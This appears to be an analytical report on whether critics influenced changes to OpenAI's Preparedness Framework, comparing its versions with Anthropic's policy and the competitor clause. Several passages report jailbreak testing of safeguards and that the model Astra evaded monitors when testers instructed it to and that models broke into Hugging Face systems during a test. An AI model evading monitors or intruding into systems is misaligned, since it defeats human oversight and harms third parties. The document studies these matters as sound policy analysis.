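# Evidence that criticism changed OpenAI's preparedness practice

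## The framework, its critics and how influence can be tested

The Preparedness Framework is OpenAI's policy for finding out whether its most capable AI models could cause severe harm and deciding what protections a model needs before public release. OpenAI adopted the first version in December 2023 and a second in April 2025, and in August 2026 announced that it would revise the policy again. OpenAI writes and interprets the policy, and can change it.

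Former employees, outside evaluators, journalists and watchdog groups have criticised the framework's text and how OpenAI applies it. Some of the changes they asked for later happened, but it is harder to establish that the criticism caused them. Over the same years, rival companies published policies, legislators passed laws, models caused incidents, and OpenAI had its own commercial and technical reasons to reorganise its testing.

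### From test to decision

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) uses the term "severe harm" for outcomes that would kill or badly injure thousands of people, or cost the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. It covers three kinds of capability that could lead to such harm: biological and chemical knowledge, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, meaning the ability to speed up AI research itself. In each area, a model reaches the High threshold if it significantly widens an existing route to severe harm, and the Critical threshold if it opens a new route with no ready precedent. In cybersecurity, for instance, a model is High if it can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, and Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without human help. High capability requires safeguards before deployment, and Critical capability also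 requires them during development.

The process starts with automated tests, which OpenAI calls scalable evaluations. Each test has a preset score that indicates the model may have reached a threshold. The testers use a version of the model that rarely refuses requests, because a model that refuses to help build a weapon may still be able to. They put the results into a Capabilities Report and send it to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of OpenAI leaders. The group can decide whether the model has crossed a threshold or ask for a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or an assessment by outsiders.

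If the model has crossed a threshold, staff write a second document, the Safeguards Report. It lists the ways the harm could happen, the protection against each, the evidence that the protections work, and the risk that remains. The Safety Advisory Group then recommends deployment, asks for more evidence, or finds the safeguards insufficient and proposes other conditions. Both reports are internal, so the public learns the results from the system card, which OpenAI usually publishes when it releases a model.

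OpenAI's leadership, meaning the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision and may reject the Safety Advisory Group's advice. The leadership also appoints the group's members and chair, and it can act without the group; OpenAI wrote into the policy that the group has no power to "filibuster". The board's Safety and Security Committee can review a decision and reverse it. The group also reviews changes to the framework, and the leadership then decides on them. A critic who wants a change therefore has to persuade or embarrass a fairly small number of people.

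The Critical threshold was hypothetical for more than two years. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, an upcoming model, and its *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the designation on 1 September. The 2025 text did not work out safeguards for that level and only required OpenAI to halt further development until it had specified some.

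### What changed between the two versions

In the first version of the framework, OpenAI (2023) tracked four categories of risk: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; persuasion; and model autonomy. It graded each from low to critical on a scorecard, both before and after safeguards. OpenAI could release a model only if it scored medium or lower with safeguards in place, and could develop it further only if it scored high or lower.

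The 2025 version dropped the low and medium grades. It also removed persuasion, which OpenAI now handles through its usage rules and its specification of model behaviour. Nuclear and radiological risks moved to a new list of "Research Categories", which OpenAI studies without setting thresholds for them. The Capabilities Report replaced the scorecard. OpenAI also introduced a Safeguards Report and, with it, admitted that its old method of running the same capability tests again on the safeguarded model had been flawed. Another addition, called the competitor clause in this report, lets OpenAI adjust its own requirements, under stated conditions, if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable protection.

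Other commitments became looser. In 2023 OpenAI had promised audits by independent third parties, tests on models fine-tuned for a particular kind of misuse, and safety drills at least once a year. In 2025 it "deprioritized" the drills and limited outside evaluation to releases that it judges warrant it, "when available and feasible". *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique that compares the two texts, alleges that OpenAI had ignored the promises about audits and fine-tuned models while they were in force, and calls the new audit wording weaker but more honest. If that is right, deleting the audit promise changed the document but not OpenAI's practice. OpenAI can also change its practice without revising the framework. Because this report is about practice, it treats new wording in the policy as only a first sign of change.

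### The main events, 2024 to 2026

The framework has drawn criticism since its first version. *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, a long commentary on the 2023 text, welcomed it but objected that nobody below the leadership held a veto and that the Critical thresholds looked too high. The Decoder noted that the second version came out shortly after reports that OpenAI had cut the time it spent on safety reviews. In August 2026 the debate extended to the preparedness staff. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, which OpenAI disputes.

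OpenAI announced most of its recent moves on its website. It published *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* in August 2026, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* in September, and both *Our first phase of embedded assessments* and *Managing frontier AI risk* in November.

| Date | Who acted | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | Current and former employees | An open letter asks AI companies to let staff warn the public about risks |
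| July 2024 | Journalists | The Washington Post reports that OpenAI rushed its safety tests of the model GPT-4o |
| September 2024 | OpenAI | The Safety and Security Committee becomes an independent oversight committee of the board |
| April 2025 | Journalists | Reports describe shorter safety reviews |
| April 2025 | OpenAI | The model GPT-4.1 comes out without a system card, which draws complaints |
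| 15 April 2025 | OpenAI | Second version of the framework |
| May 2025 | OpenAI | After withdrawing an overly flattering update of GPT-4o, the company promises to treat behaviour problems as "launch-blocking", enough by themselves to stop a release |
| May 2025 | OpenAI | The Safety Evaluations Hub, a web page of test results, opens |
| August 2025 | OpenAI and outside evaluators | The company takes up some outside recommendations on its tests of gpt-oss, models anyone can download |
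| September 2025 | California | The state law SB 53 obliges large AI developers to publish safety frameworks |
| July 2026 | OpenAI's models | During a test, models break into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models |
| 7 August 2026 | OpenAI | OpenAI cannot rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra |
| August 2026 | Journalists | The disputed report on the preparedness team appears |
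| 18 August 2026 | OpenAI | OpenAI discloses a two-week pause in some training and plans to "evolve" the framework |
| 1 September 2026 | OpenAI | OpenAI designates Astra as its first Critical model |
| 28 September 2026 | OpenAI | OpenAI publishes guidelines for safety documentation during training, with a framework to codify them still in progress |
| 16 November 2026 | OpenAI | OpenAI begins assessments by four outside groups working inside the company |
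| 18 November 2026 | OpenAI | OpenAI describes its safeguards from training to release |

Every OpenAI move in the table comes after some criticism, because criticism of OpenAI never stopped. The order of events therefore proves very little.

### How to infer a cause from a single case

OpenAI cannot be compared with an identical company that faced no criticism, so any inference about the effect of criticism has to rest on evidence from inside the case. Political scientists call this process tracing. Collier (2011), in *Understanding Process Tracing*, defines it as the systematic examination of diagnostic evidence in light of the investigator's questions and hypotheses. Evidence is diagnostic if it would look different depending on which explanation is true.

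Two of the tests Collier describes matter most here. A hypothesis must pass a "hoop" test to stay in contention, but passing does not confirm it. Finding a "smoking gun" confirms a hypothesis, or nearly does, while failing to find one weakens it only somewhat. Collier illustrates both with the Sherlock Holmes story "Silver Blaze", in which someone has drugged a stable boy and a horse trainer is dead. Simpson, a suspect, passes a hoop test because he owned a heavy stick that could have been the murder weapon, but anyone else with such a stick would pass too. Curry in the boy's supper had hidden the taste of the opium, and only a member of the trainer's household could have put the curry there. The curry is therefore a smoking gun for the theory that the plot began in the household, and also a hoop test that Simpson fails.

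Collier calls the weakest kind of test a "straw in the wind", which shifts belief only slightly, and the strongest "doubly decisive", which confirms one explanation and eliminates the others. He warns against treating the four categories rigidly, because the same clue can fall into different ones depending on the investigator's assumptions. For example, a surgical knife in the trainer's possession proves a plan to harm the horse if such knives are extremely rare, but only suggests one if they are not. The strength of much of the evidence about OpenAI also depends on the investigator's assumptions.

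### Five questions for each case

Criticism must precede a decision to have caused it, which makes timing a hoop test. Outsiders seldom know when OpenAI made a decision, however. The reports of shortened safety reviews appeared shortly before the second version of the framework, but that version was very probably already in draft, since it is a 21-page policy and the Safety Advisory Group reviews changes before the leadership approves them. The criticism therefore passes the test if judged by the publication date, but probably fails if judged by the date of the decision. The opposite error is also possible, because an evaluator may have made the same point in a private meeting months before anyone made it in public.

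The second test is how closely the change matches what the critics asked for. A loose match is weak evidence, since almost anything a company publishes fits a request for "more transparency". A close match on an unusual detail is much stronger evidence, because other causes are less likely to produce the same detail. The number of requests also matters, because if a critic makes forty suggestions, a few will match later changes by chance.

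Another factor is how the criticism could have reached the people who decide. The 2025 framework describes several routes. Employees can report violations under a policy for raising concerns, the Safety Advisory Group may ask for outside expert opinions, and OpenAI takes feedback from academics, industry bodies and the US government when it chooses which risks to track. A contracted evaluator has a route almost by definition. Bloggers have no formal route, though OpenAI's staff may still read their posts. Press coverage can reach the leadership through investors, customers and regulators, even if nobody at OpenAI agrees with it.

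OpenAI gave four reasons for the 2025 rewrite: stronger models would need safeguards that require planning, more frequent releases needed tests that scale, the number of developers was growing, and the field had learned from experience. Critics come up only under the last reason, where OpenAI mentions publications by external researchers alongside its peers' updated frameworks.

The last question, whether something else would explain the change equally well, is usually decisive. The main alternatives are rival companies' frameworks, law, incidents, and OpenAI's own priorities. Each must be tested for timing, match and route just as the criticism is, though it is tempting to examine only the favoured explanation closely.

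### Putting rough numbers on it

The logic behind these tests is Bayes' rule, which tells a reader how far to shift a belief when evidence arrives. Fairfield and Charman (2017), in *Explicit Bayesian Analysis for Process Tracing*, see in it a possible bridge between qualitative and quantitative research. In the form that uses odds, the rule is a single multiplication:

odds after the evidence = odds before × (chance of the evidence if criticism mattered ÷ chance of the evidence if it did not)

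In this report, criticism "mattered" if, without it, OpenAI would not have made the change at that time and in that form.

In this example with invented numbers, OpenAI has changed a practice, and a reader starts with even odds that criticism mattered. The new practice closely matches a critic's request. If such a match occurs in 60 per cent of cases where criticism mattered and 20 per cent of cases where it did not, it is three times as likely when criticism mattered. The reader's odds therefore rise to 3 to 1, a probability of 75 per cent.

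Now add a second cause. A new law requires much the same practice, and a change made to satisfy the law would match the critic's request 60 per cent of the time as well. If the law accounts for half of the cases in which criticism did not matter, the chance of a match in those cases is halfway between 20 and 60 per cent, which is 40. The ratio shrinks from 3 to 1.5, and the odds fall to 3 to 2. If the law accounts for all of them, the ratio is 1 and the odds go back to even. The match is as close as before, but it no longer tells the two explanations apart. (A reader who thinks the law would have forced the change anyway should also start from lower odds than 1 to 1.)

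A smoking gun, such as an internal memo crediting the critic, can decide a close case. If such a memo surfaces in 20 per cent of cases where criticism mattered and in 1 per cent where it did not, finding one multiplies the odds that criticism mattered by 20. Odds of 3 to 2 then become 30 to 1, provided the memo and the match are independent pieces of evidence. A search that finds nothing lowers the odds only to about 1.2 to 1, because most such memos never become public. Nobody can measure these percentages for a real case at OpenAI, but the exercise is useful because it requires analysts to consider how likely the same evidence would be if the critics had stayed silent.

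The arithmetic treats the two answers as mutually exclusive, but causes often work together. In a 2019 addendum, Collier cites work by Sherry Zaks showing that rival explanations can coexist or even contain one another. Criticism may help pass a law that then changes OpenAI's practice, or shape a competitor's policy that OpenAI later copies. In both cases the critics would have influenced OpenAI indirectly, and each step needs its own evidence.

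### What a company's account of itself is worth

OpenAI often explains its changes, but its explanations can't be taken at face value, because a company has reasons both to understate and to overstate the influence of outsiders. Admitting that pressure worked invites more pressure, and after an incident it may look like an admission of fault. Thanking outsiders is easy and makes a company look open. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) ends by thanking internal teams, external researchers and industry peers, without naming anyone. OpenAI would probably have written that sentence whether or not any critic had changed the policy, so the ratio, in the terms of the example, is close to 1.

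Denials have the same weakness. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported OpenAI's position that its new safety measures were not simply a reaction to the breach but part of a broader tightening as models grow more capable. On the same day, OpenAI listed the breach first of two developments that had "added urgency" to the work. The statements are consistent, because "not simply" could mean that the breach was most of the reason or only a small part of it.

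A statement about influence carries more weight when it is specific and the speaker has a reason not to make it. In two footnotes to its 2025 framework, OpenAI wrote that its two new reports parallel Anthropic's updated policy and that Meta's framework partly informed its criteria for choosing risks. Few companies like crediting competitors, so these statements deserve some belief. But saying the reports parallel Anthropic's policy is weaker than saying the policy led to them, and neither Anthropic nor Meta was acting as a critic. Critics' own claims of influence need the same scepticism, because an evaluator or campaign group that takes credit for a change has a reputation to build and sometimes funds to raise.

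### Three grades of link

Each case in the later sections gets one of three grades for the link between criticism and change. A link is documented if OpenAI or a participant has recorded the influence specifically enough to connect a particular criticism with a particular change; general thanks do not qualify. It is plausible if the timing and content fit but there is no record of the influence. It is unsupported if the evidence points to another cause. The grades measure the strength of the evidence, not the importance of the change, so even a trivial edit can have a documented link.

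A small revision of the thresholds illustrates how influence can be tested. In 2023 OpenAI set the Critical level for cybersecurity at a model that could develop working exploits for unknown flaws "across all software projects". *On OpenAI’s Preparedness Framework* found that bar too high and proposed a majority, or even a substantial percentage, of projects. The 2025 version drops the phrase and requires only "many hardened real-world critical systems". The same commentary also objected to two pairs of thresholds for biological and similar weapons, arguing that the High and Critical thresholds in each pair were so alike that they belonged at the same level. The 2025 version keeps one threshold from each pair.

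It is plausible that the commentary influenced OpenAI's two edits. The timing fits, since the edits came well over a year after the commentary, and they match it closely on details that few people would care about. However, OpenAI's change log gives no reason for either edit, and there is no record that anyone involved in deciding on them read the commentary. A careful editor at the company could have noticed without help that no model will ever break all software. The commentary also made many other suggestions, and OpenAI did not adopt the one its writer argued for at most length, a veto for the Safety Advisory Group and others.

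## Safeguards Reports and the example of rival labs

OpenAI made a larger change to the rules for models that do cross a threshold. Under the 2023 framework, the decision to release such a model depended on its score with safeguards in place. Since April 2025 OpenAI has required a Safeguards Report instead.

Fortune (2025) presented the new rule as a loosening because OpenAI would now consider releasing models it judged high risk, whereas it had previously ruled out anything above medium. Zvi Mowshowitz, the blogger who also wrote *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, disagreed. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* (thezvi, May 2025), he pointed out that both versions allowed the release of a model with dangerous abilities if safeguards reduced the risk enough. He still called the new text a retreat, because the old one had left some hope that OpenAI would judge its safeguards inadequate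 and remove the dangerous ability instead. If he is right, OpenAI may release much the same models as before but has to prove their safety in a different way.

### What the report contains and who reads it

Before writing a Safeguards Report, staff work out how the planned deployment could lead to severe harm and choose safeguards for each route. They also decide how to measure each safeguard and what level it must reach, which OpenAI calls an "efficacy threshold". The report should cover the routes, safeguards, evidence, remaining risk and any important limitations in the information. OpenAI's list of required contents does not expressly include the efficacy thresholds.

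A model that could help a novice make a known biological weapon would roughly meet OpenAI's High threshold for biological risk. One danger is that a malicious user will use it for this. OpenAI could argue that the model refuses such requests and withstands jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around refusals. It could also argue that monitors would catch the user in time, or that only trusted people have access. The evidence it suggests includes how many jailbreaks testers find for a given effort, how long staff take to patch a new one, and whether testers can open many accounts without anyone noticing.

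The other danger is a misaligned model, one that pursues aims its developers did not intend. OpenAI could argue that the model cannot carry out such tasks alone, that it reliably follows human values or instructions, that overseers would stop it, or that it lacks the permissions to do damage. "One or more" of these claims is enough for each route, and OpenAI describes its examples as illustrations rather than a checklist.

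Besides the Safety Advisory Group and leadership, the board's Safety and Security Committee can ask to see reports. Other employees can request a summary of the test results and of the group's recommendation, with limits on highly sensitive information.

OpenAI promises less to the public. For a model beyond the High threshold, it commits to publishing "information about safeguards", which it may redact or summarise to protect safety or intellectual property. The Decoder wrote that OpenAI planned to release both of its new reports with each model launch, but the framework does not commit it to doing so.

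### Why a score taken after safeguards misleads

In a hypothetical example, a model without safeguards correctly answers 80 of 100 test questions about biological weapons. OpenAI then trains it to refuse such questions, and it answers 3. Under the old scorecard, that drop could lower the model's rating from high to medium.

But the 3 only measures what happens when somebody asks plainly. A person who wants a weapon will rephrase the question, invent a cover story, or try again the next day. If each independent attempt has a 2 per cent chance of getting past the refusals, the chance that at least one of a hundred succeeds is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87 per cent. A successful jailbreak may then give the attacker most of the ability the model had before. To judge the safeguards, OpenAI would need to know how well they work against someone trying to defeat them, which repeating the original test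 does not measure.

OpenAI conceded in the ninth item of its 2025 change log that the old method was flawed, and promised a more thorough assessment of each safeguard. Companies seldom call their own safety methods flawed, so the admission is good evidence that OpenAI had come to see the problem. OpenAI did not say who had pointed it out.

### What critics had said before April 2025

Mowshowitz made a similar point in December 2023. He could accept the release of a model whose risk was robustly medium, but he worried that OpenAI might "effectively do gradient descent on our metrics until we technically pass them". Engineers use gradient descent to train a neural network, adjusting it in small steps to improve a score. He feared that OpenAI would adjust the safeguards in the same way until the test result looked acceptable.

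Mowshowitz also found an example in OpenAI's own document, where the sample scorecard described a model whose persuasiveness dropped to that of a low-quality article after mitigations. He objected that if the mitigation merely made the model refuse political requests, the model could still persuade people of many other things. He proposed testing it on harmless tasks it would not refuse, such as persuading people to drink more water, since a model that can do that can probably also sell them Coca-Cola. The same distinction between refusing and being unable undermines the old scores.

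But his remedies differed from OpenAI's. He wanted stricter thresholds and more people with a veto, and he did not ask for a separate report on safeguards. He also wanted OpenAI to stop counting most mitigations for models at the Critical level, whereas the 2025 framework still relies on safeguards at that level without specifying them.

Zach Stein-Perlman's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* states the flaw most bluntly. It calls the old plan "totally inadequate" because safeguards usually work when a user simply asks, but fail when the user jailbreaks the model. This criticism could not have caused the change, because it appeared in a review of the new version, which Stein-Perlman credited with fixing the problem.

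An earlier post, *OpenAI Preparedness scorecard* (2024), complained instead that OpenAI had released GPT-4o without the public scorecard it had promised, which was to show risk levels before and after mitigation. The writer wanted OpenAI to publish its scores and did not, in that complaint, question whether the post-mitigation scores meant anything. Five days after the post, OpenAI published a GPT-4o system card with most of what the writer wanted, but it abandoned the scorecard in 2025.

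*Mind the Mitigation Gap*, a summary of research by the safety organisation FAR.AI, called for companies to report tests from before and after mitigation, and evidence of how well their safety measures withstand attack. The call for evidence about attacks fits OpenAI's new approach well. However, even if OpenAI's staff saw the research before April 2025, they may already have settled the policy. FAR.AI also wanted companies to keep the test that OpenAI was dropping.

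It is therefore plausible that criticism led OpenAI to abandon post-mitigation scoring, but the evidence is weak. Mowshowitz identified much of the problem, and did so early enough to have influenced the change. But anyone who tests language models soon learns that refusals can be bypassed, and OpenAI employs people to bypass them, so it might have made the same change if he had written nothing. The change log doesn't mention critics, but this proves little either way, because Mowshowitz found that the log omits some of the changes.

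### Anthropic's policy beside OpenAI's

There is much better evidence for where the reports themselves came from. Anthropic, the rival company that makes the Claude models, introduced a Capability Report and a Safeguards Report on 15 October 2024, exactly six months before OpenAI did. OpenAI acknowledged the parallel in its second footnote, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) confirms it.

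| Point of comparison | Anthropic, October 2024 | OpenAI, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Routes to harm | A compelling case that staff have mapped the ways an adversary could misuse the system | The ways severe harm could happen, each matched to safeguards |
| Evidence | Attack tests showing that realistic attackers are "highly unlikely" to get consistent, dangerous help | Details of how well the safeguards work |
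| Conclusion | An affirmative case that the safeguards meet the required standard | An assessment of the remaining risk, with notable limitations |
| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The leadership, advised by the Safety Advisory Group |
| What the public gets | Summaries of the reports, without sensitive details | Information about safeguards, which OpenAI may redact or summarise |

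A smaller detail supports the same conclusion. OpenAI calls its first document a "Capabilities Report" throughout the framework, but in the footnote about Anthropic it wrote "Capability Reports", Anthropic's usual name.

The passages on noncompliance are even stronger evidence. Both companies promise to investigate "any reported or otherwise identified potential instances of noncompliance with this policy" and to take "appropriate and proportional corrective action" where reports are substantiated. They are very unlikely to have written those phrases independently. Unless both used a common template, OpenAI's drafters had Anthropic's text in front of them. In Collier's terms, this is close to a smoking gun for borrowing in general, and together with the footnote it makes Anthropic the likely model for the Safeguards Report.

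OpenAI could also have learned the lesson about scores from Anthropic's policy. The policy required testers to assume that jailbreaks and theft of the model were possible, and therefore to measure capability on models without safety mechanisms. It required the safeguards to be judged separately, by attacking them. OpenAI had already promised in 2023 to test models without mitigations, but it only added the separate judgement of safeguards in 2025.

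OpenAI did not copy everything. Anthropic set seven criteria that its safeguards against misuse had to satisfy, including rapid repair of jailbreaks and continued monitoring, while OpenAI offered similar material only as optional examples. OpenAI's framework also has no equivalent of Anthropic's promise to commission an outside review, about once a year, of whether it had followed its own procedures. But OpenAI described safeguards against misaligned models in some detail, whereas Anthropic had only said it expected to require a case addressing that risk.

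Anthropic's example explains the form of the Safeguards Report better than its timing. OpenAI explains the timing by saying that its models had until then been too weak to cause severe harm even without safeguards, and that this was about to change. A company in that position needs some way to approve safeguards, whatever its critics or competitors do. The evidence points to Anthropic's example and OpenAI's own needs as explanations for the report, and doesn't support direct criticism as one.

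### A criterion from Meta that a critic had already attacked

OpenAI has five criteria for choosing which risks to track, and in its third footnote it partly credited Meta's Frontier AI Framework for them. It must be possible to describe how the harm would happen and to measure the relevant capability. The harm must also be severe, impossible to cause with the tools that existed before frontier AI, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. These criteria matter for Safeguards Reports because OpenAI ties the reports to thresholds, which it sets only for the risks it tracks.

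Mowshowitz traced the last criterion, "instantaneous or irremediable", to Meta and wrote that he had attacked it when Meta proposed it. He suspected that OpenAI used it as the technical ground for dropping persuasion from the framework. He objected that a sufficiently persuasive model could do harm that nobody would undo, because it would have persuaded people not to. He granted that the criterion had a sensible purpose, since society can often deal with slow, reversible harms after they begin.

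In this case, a critic and a competitor pushed OpenAI in opposite directions, and OpenAI followed the competitor. One case does not establish a rule, but it is more informative than the many cases where critics and competitors wanted the same thing.

### Could critics have reached OpenAI through Anthropic?

If outsiders shaped Anthropic's policy, and OpenAI then borrowed from it, the outsiders influenced OpenAI indirectly. Anthropic wrote that its policy follows the spirit of a framework introduced by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, and it thanked "many external groups" for their guidance. It also wrote that its new way of assessing safeguards was inspired by safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Engineers write them in industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

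METR's idea spread widely. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, companies began to publish such policies in September 2023, and at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen promised to do so. So people outside the companies helped invent the kind of document that OpenAI later revised.

Whether critics caused the Safeguards Report by this route is much less clear. Anthropic said it introduced its reports because collecting all the evidence would give decision-makers a fuller picture and make it easier to get feedback. It thanked outside groups but did not connect any of them with the reports. METR also supplied Anthropic with a design, which is different from criticizing OpenAI's scores.

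Critics may also have made Anthropic's policy more influential by comparing OpenAI's policy with it. *Scaling AI Safely*, by the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, assessed both companies' policies against the same criteria. Mowshowitz made similar comparisons in 2023, praising OpenAI for planning more frequent tests and Anthropic for emphasizing the protection of models from theft. Such comparisons give the company with the weaker policy a reason to improve it. This indirect influence is plausible, but neither company has recorded it.

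### From ChatGPT agent to GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI had little use for the new procedure for a few months. In June 2025, as its models approached the High threshold in biology, it announced stronger safeguards, more testing, work with outside experts and extra security controls. On 17 July it released ChatGPT agent, a system that browses the web and runs code for its user. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but treated it as High as a precaution. Semafor's *OpenAI warns its latest model raises bioterror risk* (2025) reported the news to a wider public.

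Other companies changed their position at almost the same time. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, a post from August 2025, observed that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI all now said their best models might help extremists make biological weapons, whereas three months earlier AI companies had still said their models lacked dangerous capabilities. To prevent that, each company had to stop extremists from misusing its models online and from stealing them. The simplest explanation for four companies changing their position within months is that their models had improved.

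OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) was the first public account of safeguards for a model at this level. The safeguards included training the model to refuse risky biology requests, always-on automated classifiers, and monitors that examined suspicious exchanges more closely. VentureBeat reported that outside testers submitted 110 attacks, of which sixteen exceeded OpenAI's internal risk thresholds, and that engineers deployed fixes before launch. This tested the safeguards under attack, which the old method did not do.

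The card still omitted information that the framework made important. *ChatGPT Agent*, a critique from the following week, noted that OpenAI did not say whether it had put the High security controls in place, although the framework requires them for a model at that level. The critique added that the standard is so vague that outsiders could hardly disprove a claim to have met it. OpenAI also published nothing about the risk of misalignment.

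In August 2025, OpenAI described a different kind of safeguard for GPT-5. Earlier training had taught models to comply with a request or refuse it, depending on whether they judged it acceptable. "Safe-completions" training instead teaches the model to be as helpful as it can within the safety rules, whatever the user seems to intend. GPT-5 was safer than the older model o3, especially on questions with both harmless and harmful uses, and its remaining failures were less severe. This comparison doesn't show whether GPT-5 is safe enough.

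The tests had become considerably tougher by September 2026. For the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI had other AI models write jailbreak prompts on biology, violence and cybersecurity. Half the prompts in each test came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used to generate training data, so Astra could not do well just by having trained against the same attacker. OpenAI reported the share of attacks that Astra resisted, with 95 per cent confidence intervals. In another test, the attackers adapted to Astra's answers over several turns. If they were allowed fifty attempts, for example, Astra passed only if it gave no unsafe help in any of them. This test directly covers persistent attackers, whom the 2023 method left out.

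OpenAI also disclosed that Astra sometimes evaded the company's monitors when testers instructed it to, and that it judged Astra harder to monitor than its predecessor. OpenAI wrote far more about misalignment in the card than it had in July 2025. But it linked its stricter controls to the Hugging Face break-in and to Astra's cyber capability, so the earlier complaint probably did not prompt them.

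### The missing level of assurance

Stein-Perlman's main complaint about the 2025 framework was that OpenAI did not say how sure it had to be that its safeguards would work. It could have required, for instance, that a skilled team with a month to spare have less than a 1 per cent chance of getting usable instructions for a weapon. Instead, OpenAI promised only to "sufficiently minimize" the risk. He observed that this phrase would fit any dangerous capability, because a risk that OpenAI has sufficiently minimised is acceptable by definition. When OpenAI announced the framework, it said the document contained stronger requirements for what the phrase means. The framework added a procedure and many examples but did not give a figure.

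Anthropic had not set one either. It wrote that a principled pass mark for attack tests would depend on other things, such as how good its monitoring was and how quickly it could respond to jailbreaks. This is a fair objection to a fixed score for any single safeguard, since unreliable refusals matter less if the company catches the attacker within the hour. But it is not a good reason to leave the acceptable risk from the whole system unstated.

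The jailbreak results for Astra do not meet the demand. In that part of the card, OpenAI compared Astra with earlier models but named no score that Astra had to reach. It also ran the tests without the classifiers and other protections it uses in production, and wrote that they measure only one layer of its defences. Readers can see that this layer has improved, but not how much risk remains with all the layers in place. OpenAI may have set efficacy thresholds in the internal Safeguards Report, as its framework requires, but outsiders have not seen them and so cannot check whether the safeguards meet them.

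OpenAI came closer to the critics' position on 28 September 2026, when it called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. It described full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and doubted that they could yet be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. OpenAI also has legal duties, which OpenAI (2026) addressed in a separate Frontier Governance Framework, that give it another reason to document its safeguards.

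Anthropic had drawn on safety cases two years earlier, but its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force from February, now relies on Risk Reports instead and has sections on their publication, redaction and external review. If OpenAI adopts external review of its own reports, it will be following both a rival's example and a long-standing request from critics, and the timing alone will not show which of them influenced the decision.

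## The clause on rivals' unsafe releases

In its 2025 framework, OpenAI also made competitors' unsafe releases a possible reason to do less on safety itself. The clause makes up section 4.3, titled "Marginal risk", which means the risk that a model adds to what the world already faces. Most of OpenAI's critics wanted firmer commitments, so this change went against them.

### What the clause allows

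The clause applies if another company develops or releases a system with High or Critical capability in one of the tracked areas, without safeguards comparable to those OpenAI has committed to. OpenAI reasons that this could raise the world's baseline risk so much that its own safeguards would achieve less. If it can "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, it may adjust the level of safeguards it requires, but only in that area, so a rival's unsafe biology model would not justify weaker protection against cyberattacks. The clause does not change the capability thresholds or the duty to test models.

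OpenAI set three conditions for the adjustment. It must judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and it must publicly acknowledge making it. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's and share information to validate that claim.

In its announcement, OpenAI described the trigger more narrowly, mentioning only a rival that "releases" such a system. Under section 4.3, the rival only has to develop one. This matters because outsiders can learn far less about a model that nobody outside its developer can use.

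### A hypothetical case

Suppose a company called Rival publishes a model that anyone can download, with no safeguards. The model can help a novice make a known biological weapon. OpenAI has a model of similar ability, whose safeguards are refusals, monitoring, and identity checks on people who ask detailed biology questions. The identity checks drive customers away, so OpenAI wants to drop them.

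OpenAI can confirm the facts fairly easily here, because it can download Rival's model and run its own biology tests. If Rival offered the model only through a website, OpenAI could see the model's refusals but not the monitoring behind it. OpenAI does not define rigorous confirmation or promise that anyone outside the company will check its conclusion.

The condition about overall risk is harder to apply. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the yearly chance of a severe biological attack was 1 in 1,000 and Rival's release raised it to 10 in 1,000. Before the release, dropping the identity checks would have added 3 in 1,000. Now it would add only 0.5 in 1,000, because most of the people who would exploit the change can already use Rival's model. That increase is 5 per cent of the current risk but 50 per cent of the risk before Rival's release. OpenAI does not say which comparison counts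 or how large an increase must be to qualify as "meaningful".

The 0.5 is also a guess about what attackers would do. The High threshold covers a wide range of ability, and an attacker might still prefer OpenAI's model because it is more capable or needs no expensive hardware. If five companies each add 0.5 in 1,000 by the same reasoning, together they add 2.5 in 1,000, although each can say its own contribution was too small to matter.

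The promise of public acknowledgement is easier to keep. A paragraph in a system card might be enough, because OpenAI did not expressly commit to naming the rival, identifying the safeguard it was dropping or publishing its risk estimate.

The last condition hardly restrains OpenAI in this case, because Rival has no safeguards at all. OpenAI could also drop its monitoring and still be the more protective company. The condition is therefore weakest when the rival is most reckless, and then only the judgement about overall risk could prevent a large reduction in safeguards. With a more careful rival, each company could claim to be more protective, because one may have better refusals and the other better identity checks.

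OpenAI did not appoint a separate judge for any of this, so presumably its usual decision procedure applies.

### A quieter route through section 4.2

Rivals' deployments can also affect OpenAI's release decisions outside the clause. Under section 4.2, the Safety Advisory Group considers the baseline risk from other companies' deployments whenever it judges whether a model's safeguards are sufficient. It reviews rival models that have crossed the thresholds and any public evidence of their safeguards. The clause's conditions do not apply to this review.

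In the hypothetical case, the group could reason that identity checks now prevent very little and that the remaining safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk without them. OpenAI could regard this as applying its normal standard rather than adjusting it, and announce nothing. On a stricter reading, any loosening because of a rival falls under section 4.3. OpenAI does not explain how the two sections relate, so its promise of public acknowledgement is weaker than it looks.

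According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, developers setting thresholds can use a fixed historical baseline or consider the additional risk from their own model. OpenAI does both. Its High threshold for biology compares a model's help with the tools available in 2021, so a rival's release cannot keep a model below the threshold. But when OpenAI decides how much protection a model that reaches the threshold needs, it can consider how much risk the model adds to the risk its rivals have already created.

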